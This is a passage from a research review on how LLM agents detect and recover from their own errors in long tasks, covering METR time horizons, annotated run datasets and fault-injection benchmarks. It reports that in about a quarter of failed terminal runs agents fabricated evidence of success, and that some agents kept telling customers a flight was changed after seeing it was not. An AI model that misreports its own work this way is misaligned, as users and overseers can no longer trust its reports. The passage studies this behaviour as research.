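The formula assumes that repairs take no extra steps, but real ones do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Under a step limit, these extra steps can cancel most of the benefit of recovering. Suppose each repair takes the third agent 10 extra steps, and ignore any errors it makes during the repair. With a limit of 210 steps for its 200-step task, it can make only one repair, and its success rate falls from 82% to 38%. A limit of 230 steps allows three repairs and raises the success rate to 73%.

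Some errors, like the stock order in the watchlist example, cannot be fully repaired. In one run in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. The agent could send a correction, but that person would still have the message. If a fifth of all errors ruin the task permanently, r cannot exceed 80%. With e = 1%, even an agent that repairs every repairable error would then succeed on only 67% of 200-step tasks.

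That run also shows that errors at different steps can have very different consequences. Many are harmless, such as opening a page that turns out to be useless. The formula counts these as repaired because they don't ruin the task, so estimating r from success rates would overstate how often the agent fixes its errors. Other errors stay hidden for many steps, and the agent then has to repair the work it built on them as well.

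### What METR's long tasks show

The best-known data on task length come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks, about eight times each, and fitted the curve

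P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. The best model, o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. For 80% success, the horizons were four to six times shorter.

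The agents worked in live environments, so a run counted as a success even if the agent made a mistake and then fixed it. The horizon therefore reflects recovery but doesn't measure it separately. Kwa and colleagues came closer to measuring it by reading a sample of failed runs from GPT-4 and o1, an early reasoning model, and sorting them by type of failure.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 (31 failed runs) | o1 (32 failed runs) |
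| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

An agent that repeats a failed action has seen evidence of a problem but hasn't changed its approach. This was GPT-4's most common type of failure, accounting for 12 of its 31 failures, compared with only 2 of o1's 32. Kwa and colleagues conclude that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes, and that this is one of the main reasons they can complete longer tasks.

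The counts only partly support that conclusion. They leave out successful runs, where most completed repairs would be, so they don't give a recovery rate. The samples are small, and o1 failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did. Giving up too early also doubled, and in some of those runs the agent may have noticed the problem and stopped trying, which is another kind of recovery failure.

METR has since moved to Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite with 228 tasks (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which was too short for the newest models, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In METR's data file, last updated in May 2026 and cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 60.6 hours) and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Maldaner,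 Fourney and colleagues report in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* that the longest horizon measured in 2026 is above 16 hours.

These estimates increasingly depend on statistical choices because the best models now solve most of the suite. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

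In the 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes. If failure rates were constant and the two suites comparable, the rise to 12 hours would mean that e(1 − r) had fallen to about a twelfth of its earlier value. This could happen if agents made a twelfth as many errors, or if they made as many as before but repaired about 92% of them instead of none. We can't tell from the horizon which of these explanations, or what mixture of them, is correct.

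### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined the shape of the curve in METR's data and proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. This is the formula from the start of the section with minutes in place of steps. The success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

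If an agent fails at a constant rate, its 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 2025 figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports METR's revised figures from March 2026 as about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The revision moved the ratio from below the predicted value to above it, although the model's behaviour had not changed.

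Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any of them fails the whole task, and that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict about 6%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the slower decline may reflect the mix of abilities in the human data.

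Even if the failure rate is constant, the inference about recovery is weak. An agent that repairs nine errors in ten also has a constant failure rate if it repairs them equally well throughout the task. Its half-life is ten times longer than it would be without repair. A constant rate is evidence against the agent getting better at recovery during the task, but it doesn't show that r is low.

Later analyses disputed that the failure rate is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts that Hamilton (2026) fitted more flexible curves and found that the failure rate seemed to fall during a task, more for people than for AI models. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and now thinks agents' failure rates decline during a task.

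Zhao argues that the curve cannot establish this either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 480 minutes on the rest. It succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks overall. A constant failure rate would then predict 34% on two-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 45%. Its failure rate never changes on any task, but it appears to become more reliable the longer it works because its failures on long tasks fall mostly on the hard ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay.

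Zhao addresses this problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. Let P be the average success rate on tasks of a given length. If those tasks were all equally hard, two runs would both succeed with probability P². If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved others, the probability would be P, because the second run would always end like the first. Agreement between runs therefore shows how much tasks differ, and Zhao accounts for those differences to work out how the failure rate changes during a task. For the five frontier models in METR's original release, the result is evidence against a failure rate that stays constant or falls on average. In Time Horizon 1.1, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

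That result rests on strong assumptions, including that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Zhao notes that the time humans take on a task may be only a loose measure of its difficulty, and that only experiments with the same task at several lengths could settle the question. For now, METR's data don't show whether agents fail more or less often as a task goes on, let alone whether recovery is the reason.

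### The same subtasks alone and inside a project

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026), released in December, comes closer to such an experiment. It turned 32 everyday projects collected from people of varied backgrounds into tasks in a simulated world of 70 web applications. Later parts of a project depend on earlier decisions, calculated values and files, and a run can take thousands of steps. An average of 195 criteria per project determine which subtasks the agent has completed.

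The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal scaffold and 38.5% with a more elaborate one. No agent completed a whole project. When Chua gave agents some of the subtasks on their own, they did substantially better than on the same subtasks inside complete projects. Since the subtasks and scoring criteria were the same, the drop must come from something about working within the project.

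An agent may pass fewer subtasks inside a long project than when it gets the same subtasks alone, and poor recovery is one possible reason. If the agent calculates a budget wrongly at the start and never corrects it, every later subtask that uses the budget can fail. But a long history can cause the same drop without any uncorrected error. Suppose an agent passes 60% of subtasks alone and 42% inside projects. Perhaps 30% of the project subtasks fail because they start from wrong inputs that the agent never repairs, and the agent still passes 60% of the rest. Or all the inputs may be right, and the long history lowers its success on every subtask to 42%. Better recovery from earlier errors would close the gap only in the first case.

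There is evidence that long histories do this kind of harm. Sinha and colleagues found some loss of accuracy even when every earlier answer was correct. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a single agent that, as its conversation grows, keeps making small edits to the same code with little improvement. Restarting the agent in fresh sessions stops this repetition. Reworking the same code is arguably also a failure to recover, but here a shorter history helps without making the agent better at repairing errors.

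An agent working on a project also has to keep track of what the user wants as requests accumulate. In *Take It From Here*, Chen (2026) had coding agents take over existing software projects, with the full history of earlier requests. On average, the agents delivered all the requested changes in 4.95% of cases. When Chen gave them a correct statement of everything the software should now do, the figure rose only to 8.11%. Most of the resulting programs still built and kept their old functions, but only 9% passed the tests for the new ones. Since most failures remained even when the agents had the correct requirements, they must also have had trouble with the programming itself.

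To find out how much of the drop in *HandsOffBench* comes from failure to recover from errors, a test could change the agent's files and its history separately. One run could correct the files halfway through a project but keep the long history. Another could clear the history but keep the damaged files. If correcting the files restored most of the lost performance, uncorrected errors would be the main cause of the drop. If clearing the history restored most of it, the main cause would be the length of the work.

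## Recovery observed in ordinary runs

The simplest way to count errors and repairs within runs is to let an agent work, then mark in the record when each error began and when the agent recognised and resolved it. Nobody plants errors or offers help, so the errors are the agent's own and any recovery is self-recovery.

### The ReInBench dataset

In October 2026, Duan and colleagues published ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 runs taken from existing archives and annotated in this way. In 986 of them, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 attempt OSWorld's desktop tasks. In the other 273, GPT-5 attempts Online-Mind2Web's tasks using the SeeAct scaffold.

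Two models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, independently annotated the runs. For each error, they also specified the visible state that would prove the agent had recovered. Failed repair attempts counted as part of the original error, but an error that came back after a successful repair counted as a new one. Three researchers then each checked every label against the record. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and settled the labels together.

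This procedure is better at removing false labels than at finding missing ones. It has no reliable way to catch an error that both models overlooked. The agent probably overlooked many of those errors too, so the published recovery rates may be somewhat too high.

### How often and how fast the agents recovered

The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors. They repaired 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, but this difference doesn't show that errors on websites are harder to repair. A different agent did the web tasks, and its records contained no screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence that a repair had worked.

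| Model | Tasks | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5, but it also made more of them, so it left slightly more unrepaired. A user who cares about the final state of their files would have little reason to prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5, despite its higher recovery rate.

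The median time from the start of an error to its repair was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Agents typically recognised the error after about one step. Among desktop repairs with a visible moment of recognition, 73.3% came within two steps of it. The slowest repairs took 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. These times cover only errors that agents repaired, and an agent that has gone five steps without fixing an error may never fix it.

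The three desktop agents didn't make errors on the same tasks, so Duan and colleagues also compared them on tasks where all three had made at least one. On those tasks, the recovery rates were 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi K2.5. The gap between the two Claude models hardly changed, but Kimi's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet shrank from 15 points to 9, because part of that lead had come from making errors on different tasks.

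The agents also differed in which tasks they recovered on. Duan and colleagues looked at the shared tasks on which at least one agent repaired all its errors. All three agents did so on only 7.8% of these tasks, and exactly one agent did so on 52.9%. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because each agent attempted each task once.

All four models are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and the GPT-5 runs date from August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 20 points higher. This suggests that current agents recover more often than these models did, but ReInBench has no runs that could confirm it.

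### Repairs, later errors and finished tasks

In 727 runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Repairing some errors was no better than repairing none, perhaps partly because runs in the "some" group must have at least two errors, while the other groups include runs with just one.

The same problem affects the 60.0% figure. If an agent has a 55% chance of repairing each error, it will repair everything in 55% of runs with one error but in only 17% of runs with three. So the runs in which agents repaired everything will tend to have few errors, and many would have gone well anyway. Some agents finished the task without repairing anything, perhaps because their errors were harmless. Others repaired every marked error and still failed, possibly because they ran out of steps or made a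 mistake the annotators missed.

Duan and colleagues also asked whether repairing one error helps with the next. They paired each repaired error with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents repaired the later error in 76.0% of pairs where both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and in 47.5% of pairs where the types differed. In same-type pairs where both repairs could be timed, the second repair took no longer than the first in 79.4% of cases.

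The agent may have reused what it learned from the first repair. But the first repair also shows that the agent can fix this type of error on this task, so we would expect a high repair rate for the second error even without any learning. Runs with many errors also have a large effect on the count. An agent that types into the wrong field six times and corrects it each time contributes 15 same-type pairs, although it evidently hasn't learned to avoid the mistake.

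Whether an agent will recover is partly predictable at the time of the error. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor that uses the task and up to five steps ending with the error. Depending on the agent, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that would stay unrepaired, compared with 44% to 57% for a language model asked directly. They didn't test whether intervening at those points would have prevented the tasks from failing.

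### When errors in terminal runs become final

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs by seven models in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error.

In the 1,184 failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps, the annotators marked the decisive error (median step 7), the point after which the agent never got back on course (about step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (about step 16). In one run, GPT-5 tried at step 2 to move into a code repository, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent assumed it was in the right place and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when it tried to add its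 work to the repository.

Zhao and colleagues date the point of no return in that run to step 6, but they judged this in hindsight. They call an error unrecoverable if the agent didn't recover from it, and they acknowledge that recovery may still have been possible. An agent that responded to the message at step 23 by moving the website into the repository might have finished the task.

Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%). But in 92% of the successful runs the agent responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of the failed runs. This is some of the best evidence that using feedback matters, though the comparison probably favours the successful runs, because recovery never became impossible in them and the agent had the whole run to respond.

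Most failed runs continued long after the agent had gone wrong, and only 18% ended soon after. In 24% of failed runs, the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and those attempts accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26%, the agent fabricated evidence to support a claim of success, so an agent's report that it fixed an error is weak evidence that it did.

### What agents do after a failed action

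A program can count some recovery behaviour without annotators. When the environment rejects an action, the program can check whether the agent repeats it, gets stuck in a loop or eventually completes the task. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, did this for three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model in two household simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. The model receives a first-person image of the room and chooses one action at a time, such as grabbing a glass. When an action is impossible, the simulator returns a short error message and the view stays the same.

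| Simulator and model size | Tasks with a failed action | Failed request repeated at once | Tasks with a loop | Success after a failed action | Success without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VirtualHome, 4 billion parameters | 64.5% | 74.5% | 45.5% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| VirtualHome, 9 billion | 53.5% | 33.0% | 79.5% | 9.3% | 10.8% |
| VirtualHome, 27 billion | 29.0% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 37.9% | 72.5% |
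| ALFWorld, 4 billion | 73.9% | 71.8% | 94.8% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| ALFWorld, 9 billion | 79.9% | 41.7% | 72.4% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| ALFWorld, 27 billion | 75.4% | 18.4% | 42.5% | 25.7% | 30.3% |

A loop here means five identical requests in a row, or six steps of switching between two actions. The loop column covers all tasks, including those without a failed action. The last column follows from the paper's overall success rates but does not appear in the paper.

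Larger models were much less likely to repeat a request that had just failed. They were also more likely to complete the task after a failure, which Albinhassan and colleagues count as better recovery. But most of this increase seems to reflect a better ability to do the tasks at all, because in five of the six rows the model did almost as badly when none of its actions failed (last column). Only the largest model in VirtualHome did far worse after a failed action than when none failed, and the tasks on which its actions failed may have been harder.

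Trying something different does not always help either. Embodied-R1.5, a model specialised for physical tasks, repeated a failed request in VirtualHome only 4.6% of the time. But it got into loops in 58.0% of the tasks, often by turning its view back and forth, and completed 0.7% of the tasks in which an action had failed.

### Using a model to find the repairs

Few benchmarks score recovery. In their survey of terminal agents, Bin and colleagues sorted benchmarks into 11 groups and found that only one group, debug-gym and OctoBench, measures it explicitly. For other benchmarks, researchers have to find recovery in the records of agents' runs, and people can read only a limited number of records.

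Bin and colleagues automated the work. A program searches a run for possible failures and extracts a window around each one, from two steps before to eight steps after. A judge model then assesses whether the agent tried to address the failure and whether the attempt resolved it or clearly moved the task past it. An unrelated command that happens to succeed doesn't count. The judge model also labels the type of repair, such as a corrected path, a rollback or a workaround.

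Bin and colleagues applied this scheme to DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a simple scaffold on four benchmarks. The recovery rate ranged from 67.0% to 85.5%, although the agent solved only 23.8% to 59.1% of the tasks. The recovery rates are high partly because they include only failures that the agent tried to fix. If ten commands fail in a run, and the agent ignores five of them and fixes four of the others, its recovery rate is 80%, even though six failures remain unresolved. The search also starts from failures visible in the record, so it will miss most silent errors. The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had also produced the runs. Bin and colleagues spot-checked its labels by hand but treat the rates only as auxiliary indicators.

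Snorkel AI, a company that sells AI training data, published a larger count in *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026), which covers about 4,000 errors in 1,805 coding runs by eight models. This count also relied on a language model to find and label the errors. Agents repaired 95.0% of the errors in runs that passed and 73.5% in runs that failed. Most of the error types it describes come with a clear message, such as a missing permission or an unknown option. Even the 73.5% rate would be far too optimistic for an error that produces no message, such as building a website in the wrong folder.

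### Reports from real use

Benchmark runs do not show how well recovery works when a user's own files are at stake. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) searched for public evidence on 50 scaffolds and runtimes, the software that keeps agents running and manages their state. The review covers their recovery mechanisms, such as resuming from a checkpoint, undoing the agent's changes, asking a person for approval and keeping a log, so it mostly concerns recovery by the user and the software together and contains little about self-recovery.

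Hapuarachchi found 128 cases in which a user described relying on one of these mechanisms in real work. The run recovered fully in 19, partially in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Resuming from a checkpoint led to full recovery in 1 of 27 cases, and undoing changes in 1 of 15. When one user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit by the agent, they also lost their own unsaved changes to the project. Logs had the best record, with 7 full recoveries in 25 cases and no outright failures, because they let people work out what had happened and fix it.

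These numbers don't give a failure rate. For 98 of the 128 cases, the only evidence from users is issues on GitHub, the site where developers share code and report bugs. People file an issue when something has gone wrong, so users whose undo button worked have no reason to file one, and users who never noticed the damage don't file one either. Language models also did the initial labeling, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

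Agents appear to do much better in sessions that weren't selected for complaints. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents, a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions 50 or higher for success, and the lowest ratings were between 2 and 15. But the most common type of user meticulously corrected the agent's output, so many of those successes may have depended on a person finding the errors.

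Other deployed systems help agents automatically. *Wink* (2026) describes a tool that detects when a coding agent is misbehaving and sends it a correction. When agents still failed to recover, the most common reason was that they ignored the correction, which happened in 37% of the cases examined. Field data like these can show whether a product's safeguards work, but not how often the agent would have recovered alone.

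### Different errors and uncertain causes

When agents work undisturbed, each makes its own errors, and some errors are much easier to repair than others. In Snorkel AI's data, agents repaired 85% of errors in entering commands but only 35% of network errors. Suppose two agents both repair errors at these rates. The first makes 80 command errors and 20 network errors, and repairs 75 of the 100. The second is more careful and makes 20 of each, repairing 24 of the 40. The second agent has the lower recovery rate, 60% against 75%, even though it leaves 16 errors unrepaired and the first leaves 25.

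Comparing agents on the same tasks, as Duan and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because two agents can still make different mistakes. A fairer comparison would start every agent from the same error.

It is also hard to show that repairs cause success. Snorkel AI concludes from its figures that recovering from errors, rather than avoiding them, separates passed runs from failed ones. The failed runs did have only slightly more errors, 2.71 against 2.09. But hard tasks may produce errors that are difficult to repair and also make runs more likely to fail for other reasons. The measures of recovery and success also overlap, since an error that ends a run counts both as unrepaired and as the reason the run failed.

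*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 coding agents attempted the same 500 tasks. Among runs on the same task, failed runs tended to be shorter than successful ones. Earlier studies had found that failed runs tend to be longer, which might suggest that agents should stop sooner, but this pattern arose because hard tasks made runs both longer and more likely to fail.

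Even the comparison within tasks has a weakness, because the successful and failed runs come from different agents, which may differ in much more than how long they keep working. The link between repair and success has the same problem. Measuring how much a repair contributes would require continuing the same run twice, once with the error repaired and once without.

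## Tests that inject faults into a running task

Fault injection is one way to run the same task twice with a single difference. The tester picks a task the agent can do, breaks something outside the agent at a chosen moment, and compares the result to that of a run without the fault. Engineers tested databases and networks this way long before AI agents existed. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that the method became standard in reliability testing because testers can control the failures and repeat them exactly.

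### Placing the fault

A small program sits between the agent and its tools, and normally passes calls and results through unchanged. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes three settings for such a program: which connection it interferes with, which call triggers it, and which fault it injects. It might wait for the second account lookup and return an error instead of the customer's data. It also logs every fault it causes, because a run in which the agent never called the broken tool provides no evidence about recovery.

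The task has to remain solvable. If the only tool that can find the customer's lines permanently stops working, every agent fails, however well it responds. Testers therefore provide a second tool or let the broken one work again on the next call.

Some tests inject faults at random. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this at each tool step, so longer tasks tend to have more faults. If each step has a 10% chance of a fault, a task of 5 steps has a 41% chance of at least one, and a task of 20 steps has an 88% chance. This is realistic for an unreliable service, but the results then depend on the length of the task as well as the agent's ability to recover. Injecting a single fault at a fixed point avoids this problem.

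### A function that stops working

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) guaranteed a second route by giving each of their 830 questions two separate solutions. They turned database queries into 4,450 small functions that the agent can search and call. For example, one query lists the salaries of everyone who reports to a manager called Payam. The agent can call one function that takes the manager's first name and returns the list, or it can call two, the first to find Payam's employee number and the second to list the people under that number. The functions have names like function_987, so the agent must read their documentation to learn what they do.

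The test disables the first function the agent tries from either solution. For the rest of the run, that function returns a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function." Any agent that gets onto a correct path therefore encounters the fault, and the message includes an instruction for what to do next.

| Model | Correct without the fault | Correct with the fault | Relative drop |
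| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 45% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of them is a reasoning model, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. In 53% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues removed the search and put three functions in the prompt, the fault lowered Qwen 2.5's accuracy very little. With 81 functions in the prompt, its accuracy under the fault fell below 40%. Much of the apparent poor recovery in the table is therefore difficulty finding a substitute among thousands of functions. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but the fault lowered their accuracy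 by a similar proportion.

In another experiment, the agents had only functions that could not answer the question, so the right response was to stop and tell the user. Llama 3.3 often gave up before it reached the turn limit, while Qwen 2.5 mostly kept trying. A test with only solvable tasks would not reveal this difference, and might reward Qwen 2.5 for its persistence.

### The conditional recovery rate

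An agent that fails a question with the fault might have failed it anyway. To separate the two cases, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, ran every task in pairs. Both runs in a pair use the same task and the same random seed, but only one has a fault. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the unbroken run of pair i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let Fᵢ be the same for the run with the fault. Then

conditional recovery rate = Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

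The conditional recovery rate is the share of faulted runs that succeed, counted only where the agent succeeds without the fault. In the main study, published in October 2026, the run without the fault succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 pairs, or 83.5%. The faulted run also succeeded in 1,124 of those 2,406, so the conditional recovery rate is 46.7%. Dividing by all 2,880 pairs would give 39.0%, because it would include the 474 pairs in which the agent failed even without the fault.

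*Hell or High Water* doesn't report paired results for each question, but its totals set an upper limit on the conditional rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4% of the questions correctly without the fault and 41.1% with it, so it got at most 58% of the questions it could answer without the fault right again with it. The rate is lower if it got some questions right only with the fault.

The recovery rate can mislead when two agents can do different tasks. Suppose agent A can do only 50 easy tasks and recovers on 40 of them. Agent B can do the same 50 and another 50 harder ones, and it recovers on 45 of the easy tasks and 25 of the hard ones. A's rate is 80% and B's is 70%, although B recovers on more of the tasks that both can do. The comparison should use only those shared tasks, as Sah and colleagues did when they compared their two main models.

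An agent can also succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next. On a database task in UndoBench, the unbroken run succeeded in 48 of 80 pairs for each recovery method. With the simplest method, the faulted run succeeded in 52% of those 48. The fault may not explain all of the failures, because an agent that succeeds only 60% of the time could easily fail a second attempt without one. Sharing a seed helps only until the fault, when the model starts reading different input and the runs can diverge. A second unbroken run with a different seed would give a fairer baseline than 100%.

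### Lost confirmations and double payments

In the main study, an agent asks a payment service to renew a subscription for 1,200 dollars. The service charges the customer, but the connection drops before its reply arrives, so the agent sees a timeout. It would have seen the same timeout if the request had never reached the service. If the agent sends the request again after a successful charge, the customer pays twice. If it assumes the payment went through when it didn't, the subscription lapses.

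The agent can avoid both outcomes by looking up the payment before it tries again. The software can also attach an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Checking that the subscription is active won't catch a double payment, so the checker also has to read a log of everything the service did.

Under the simplest method, where the scaffold resends a failed call up to three times, 53.3% of the faulted runs produced a duplicate effect. This figure and the 46.7% recovery rate come from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The results also depended heavily on the fixed retry rules and the services being called. Idempotency keys raised the recovery rate from 42.8% to 53.5%, but only three of the twelve test workflows used a service that supported them. In the subscription task, the keys raised recovery from 40% to 100%. In a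 contract renewal task, where the service ignored the keys, recovery was 0% with or without them.

Sah and colleagues later repeated the test with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. With simple retries, these much newer models recovered in only 21% and 22% of cases, about half the rate of the small Llamas. With idempotency keys, their combined rate was 33.2%, and it rose to 97.2% when the researchers made the services in all twelve workflows honour the keys. Since the models had not changed, a low conditional recovery rate can reflect a poorly designed service at least as much as a poor agent.

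In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed 96 recorded model responses instead of running a live model. Xu fed them through different versions of the software that executes an agent's actions, and crashed the software at set points. In 200 crash and replay tests, the full version never repeated an action, while each of the simpler versions did so 117 times. Xu then switched off the step that checks with the outside system after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened.

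### Before, during or after the change

Sah and colleagues also varied when the fault occurred. In four workflows, they could trigger it before the outside system changed anything, halfway through the change, or after the change but before the confirmation. The table gives the conditional recovery rates of Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 combined.

| Recovery method | Before the change | During the change | After the change |
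| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resend the call | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Resend with an idempotency key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Keep a local log, then resend | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Check the outside system, then resend if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

If a fault occurs before the change, the agent can safely resend the request without checking first, because nothing has happened yet. If it occurs after the change, checking first helps. Faults partway through the change are the hardest to handle, because the work is half done and the agent can neither simply repeat it nor treat it as finished.

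The 25.9% comes entirely from one workflow, the launch of a new version of a cloud service. The check showed that the new version was already running, so the agent only had to direct users to it and recovered every time. In a task using the version-control program Git, the interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked every further command, and the recovery method had no step for removing it. An agent free to investigate might have deleted the file. The researchers added the check-first method after the main study, and four workflows are too few to show how well it works in general.

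### Tools that return plausible wrong results

An agent can tell from a timeout that something went wrong. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared such announced faults with well-formed but wrong results, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind of fault could happen once or persist for the rest of the run. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, many of them interchangeable. The fault affects whichever tool in an interchangeable group the agent calls first, and the others keep working.

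Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71%. The table gives their success rates under each kind of fault, both with a standard prompt and with one that warned of tool failures and suggested how to respond.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude with warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini with warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error message, once | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
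| Error message, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Wrong result, once | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Wrong result, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

A wrong result that a second call would have corrected did far more harm than a permanently broken tool. The warning raised Gemini's success on one-off wrong results from 7% to 43%, so much of the problem was that it didn't check results without being warned. Zhu and colleagues also measured recovery separately from finishing the task. They counted a retry, a switch to another tool or, where no solution remained, a sensible decision to stop. Across nine models given the warning, recovery averaged 37 percentage points lower after wrong results than after error messages.

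Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point gain in ordinary task success but only a 5-point gain in recovery. The models come from several companies and differ in much more than size, so this is only weak evidence that recovery improves more slowly than ordinary task success as models grow.

An agent that relies on a wrong result may have ignored evidence against it or never looked for any. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *SSCBench* to distinguish these cases. They used the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and injected a fault only if the same agent had already solved the task without one. They also confirmed that the agent could discover each fault through an ordinary tool call before it had to use the false information.

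In one of their faults, the agent changes a flight reservation and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays as it was. Across five models, the agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those 101, it never reread the reservation. In 27, it reread the reservation only after it had relied on the report, typically after telling the customer that the flight was changed. In the other 17, it had already seen the unchanged reservation. The main weakness was therefore failing to check in time. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in none of its 30.

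In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent read the reservation too late, it no longer stood by the false claim at the end, so the late reading was often enough to correct the mistake. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had seen the evidence beforehand and relied on the report anyway, it still stood by the claim.

The tool's design also affected the result. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation, the number that did so fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

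### Pushing a desktop agent off course

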